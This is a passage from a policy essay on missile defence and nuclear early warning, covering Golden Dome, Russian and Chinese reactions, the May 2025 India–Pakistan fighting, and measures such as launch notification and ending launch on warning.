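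In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects this problem to grow. At present, building another missile usually costs less than building the interceptors to stop it. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could let the country that leads in AI design and make military hardware at a tenth of the cost. In his example, the cost of an interceptor falls to $100,000 while a rival's missile still costs $1 million.

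Pimpale's own figures support a smaller saving. At the two space companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI made all that work free. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing, which he considers possible because the price of many parts includes a lot of engineering work.

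Lamb and Grego argue that opponents respond to what a missile defence might become as well as to what it can do now. American officials can say that Golden Dome's first stage is not meant to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, but an interceptor that can hit a North Korean warhead may be able to hit a Chinese one, and a later president could change the system's aims. A budget of hundreds of billions of dollars also gives opponents reason to expect a more capable system.

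Poor interceptor performance is a better reason for calm. If each interceptor succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, about 41 of the 100 surviving warheads would get through. Decoys would also help the retaliating side. If each warhead travelled with three convincing decoys, the defence would face 400 objects and could fire only one interceptor at each, so about 50 warheads would get through even at a 50 per cent success rate.

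Six warheads might also be enough to deter an attack, since they could destroy six cities. Even in the defender's favourable case, the chance of stopping all six is only about one in 600. A cautious president would not start a nuclear war on those odds, but a cautious opponent may not want to rely on that. McDonnell and colleagues point out that a defence could embolden leaders who overestimate it.

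### How Russia and China have reacted to Golden Dome

In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and a rejection of the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They meant that limiting missiles makes little sense for a country whose rival can build unlimited defences. According to Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, they also accused the United States of deliberately seeking a first-strike capability.

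China and Russia repeated their complaint about Golden Dome in May 2026, days after Trump had met Xi, calling the project "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*). They also called the United States irresponsible for not working on a replacement for the expired New START treaty, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*. In October Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said the project would put strike weapons in space in the near future, RIA Novosti reported.

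These statements are partly propaganda, since Russia and China are building missile defences themselves. According to Asia Times's summary of a 2020 book by the scholar Tong Zhao, American analysts suspect China of exaggerating its fears to justify a larger arsenal. Zhao also found that Chinese experts do not believe American assurances that American missile defences are only for countries such as North Korea. China could be exaggerating a fear that it really has.

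Russia's weapons programmes are consistent with a fear of American missile defence, and they are better evidence of that fear than its statements. On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a second successful test of its Sarmat ICBM, which Stein says can fly south over Antarctica, avoiding American radars that face north. The Soviet Union deployed a missile with a similar route in the 1960s, when the United States was developing an earlier missile defence. Golden Dome cannot have prompted Sarmat, whose development began long before it, but it gives Russia another reason to continue the programme.

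Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention missile defence, early warning or AI. The leaders set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If the three governments hold the dialogue, it could still be a useful place to discuss warning systems.

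### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is recent evidence of how two nuclear powers behave when missiles can arrive within minutes. On 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, two weeks after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two countries attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles until they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

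India credited much of its defence to Akashteer, an army network that combines radar data and passes targets to air-defence units. The government said Akashteer had stopped every incoming projectile during a night of Pakistani missile and drone attacks. That claim is too strong, because an Indian military briefing on 10 May had already acknowledged limited damage to equipment and personnel at several air bases. India has not released the numbers of targets, misses or false tracks. Indian media often describe Akashteer as AI, but conventional software can combine radar data and share targets, as the American IBCS does.

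Akashteer probably helped units share information and avoid firing at the same target. But its performance is weak evidence about nuclear warning, because it directs guns and missiles against aircraft and drones and does not advise leaders on nuclear retaliation. At most, a defence that stops many drones might reduce the pressure on a government to hit back hard.

The more worrying episode was India's attack on Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. That July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Faster software might have given them a few more seconds, but radar cannot detect what is inside a missile. The Pakistani military could only judge from context or wait for the missile to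 land.

Pakistan's military announced during the fighting that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. The top generals of India and Pakistan later said the fighting had not come close to nuclear use, although the Pakistani general warned of miscalculation in a future crisis.

According to SIPRI, short flight times between India and Pakistan put pressure on leaders to respond quickly, but the prospect of fallout on their own territory gives them a reason for restraint. A ballistic missile would take only about seven minutes to cover the roughly 700 km between Islamabad and New Delhi, which leaves almost no time to launch on warning. In May 2025 neither government treated an incoming missile as the start of a nuclear war, which is evidence against the idea that short warning makes escalation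 almost automatic. But this is one case, and leaders who had relied on launching before impact might have interpreted the attack on Nur Khan differently.

### Remedies that a country can adopt alone

Keeping the satellite and radar chains separate is probably the best value, because it deals directly with shared errors and needs no agreement with a rival. Engineers could still fuse the data for interceptors, which need an accurate picture quickly. For nuclear warning, each sensor would have its own software, training data and display, and officers would see both findings before any combined score. Different teams should write the two programs, since one team may make the same mistake twice. Separate chains would cost more and might take a few seconds longer, and they would not help if both sensors correctly detected a harmless rocket.

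Governments could also decide in advance how to allocate the minutes that software saves. If a new system cut assessment by two minutes, a written rule could reserve both for checking the raw sensor data. Exercises would show whether staff followed the rule. A president could abandon the rule in a crisis, but crews who had practised it would at least know how to use the time.

Horowitz recommends training for everyone who uses the software, from warning crews to the officials they advise. Training is cheap and useful, but it cannot help people recognize an error that looks exactly like a real attack.

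### Remedies that need a rival's agreement

Advance notice of launches helps crews dismiss real rockets that are not part of an attack. Norway's notice would have helped in this way in 1995 if it had reached the Russian radar crews. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches, and Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, presents the 1988 agreement as a model of how such measures can survive very bad relations.

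The United States and China have no similar agreement. On 6 July 2026 China test-fired a submarine-launched missile into the Pacific. New Zealand's foreign minister complained that notice had come only "hours" beforehand, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* reports that the US State Department said the notice also contained too few details.

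On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for advance notice of all launches of ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, points to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with 145 participants that China has not joined. According to the text from Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the countries want at least 24 hours' notice, which should state the general type of missile, the launch area, the planned direction and the time window.

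Chinese state media rejected the call for advance notice of missile launches. Global Times' *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026) argued that Washington's real aim was to keep China's nuclear forces under its control. But such notice would reveal little about a missile that American satellites will observe anyway, and China already gives some notice. CSIS's *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (2026) argues for a formal agreement because China's notices in 2024 and 2026 did not follow the Hague procedures. Early-warning crews would still have to check each rocket's path, since an attacker could send a false notice.

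Advance notice of launches has other limits. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan after about seven minutes. No notification agreement can give advance warning of an accident, so the two countries would also need a telephone line that someone answers at once.

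Sharing warning data could help officers recognise false alarms when no rocket has been launched. If Russian officers saw an apparent launch from North Dakota, American data could show that no missile had left its silo. The United States and Russia planned a Joint Data Exchange Center for this purpose, but the plan failed because of distrust and disputes over missile defence. Shared data would be most valuable to Russia, whose warning satellites are few and may not all work. In a severe crisis, however, Russian officers might suspect the Americans of sending false data, and a sudden break in the feed could look like preparation for an attack. Shared data would therefore work best as a third source alongside a country's own satellites and radars.

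Stein notes that the limits on interfering with satellites that monitor nuclear forces lapsed with New START. A new promise not to attack warning sensors would be hard to keep for satellites that also guide conventional interceptors, because an enemy would have a strong military reason to disable them. It would be easier to keep if a few satellites served only nuclear warning, but that would give up some of the savings from shared equipment.

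Ending launch on warning would do the most to stop a false alarm from causing a nuclear war. Leaders could still respond to a false alarm by dispersing bombers or moving to shelters, but they would not launch. A country with many submarines at sea could accept the risk of losing its silo missiles more easily than China could.

Nobody outside a country could verify its promise not to launch early, because the same satellites, missiles and communications would still make an early launch possible. Even so, a country could benefit from adopting the policy alone, since the policy mainly protects it against its own false alarms. Missile defence makes the choice harder. In the invented example, waiting would cut the number of warheads that got through from 800 to six, and a government that believed such figures would be reluctant to wait. Limits on interceptors, or more missiles that can survive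 an attack, would make waiting easier to accept.
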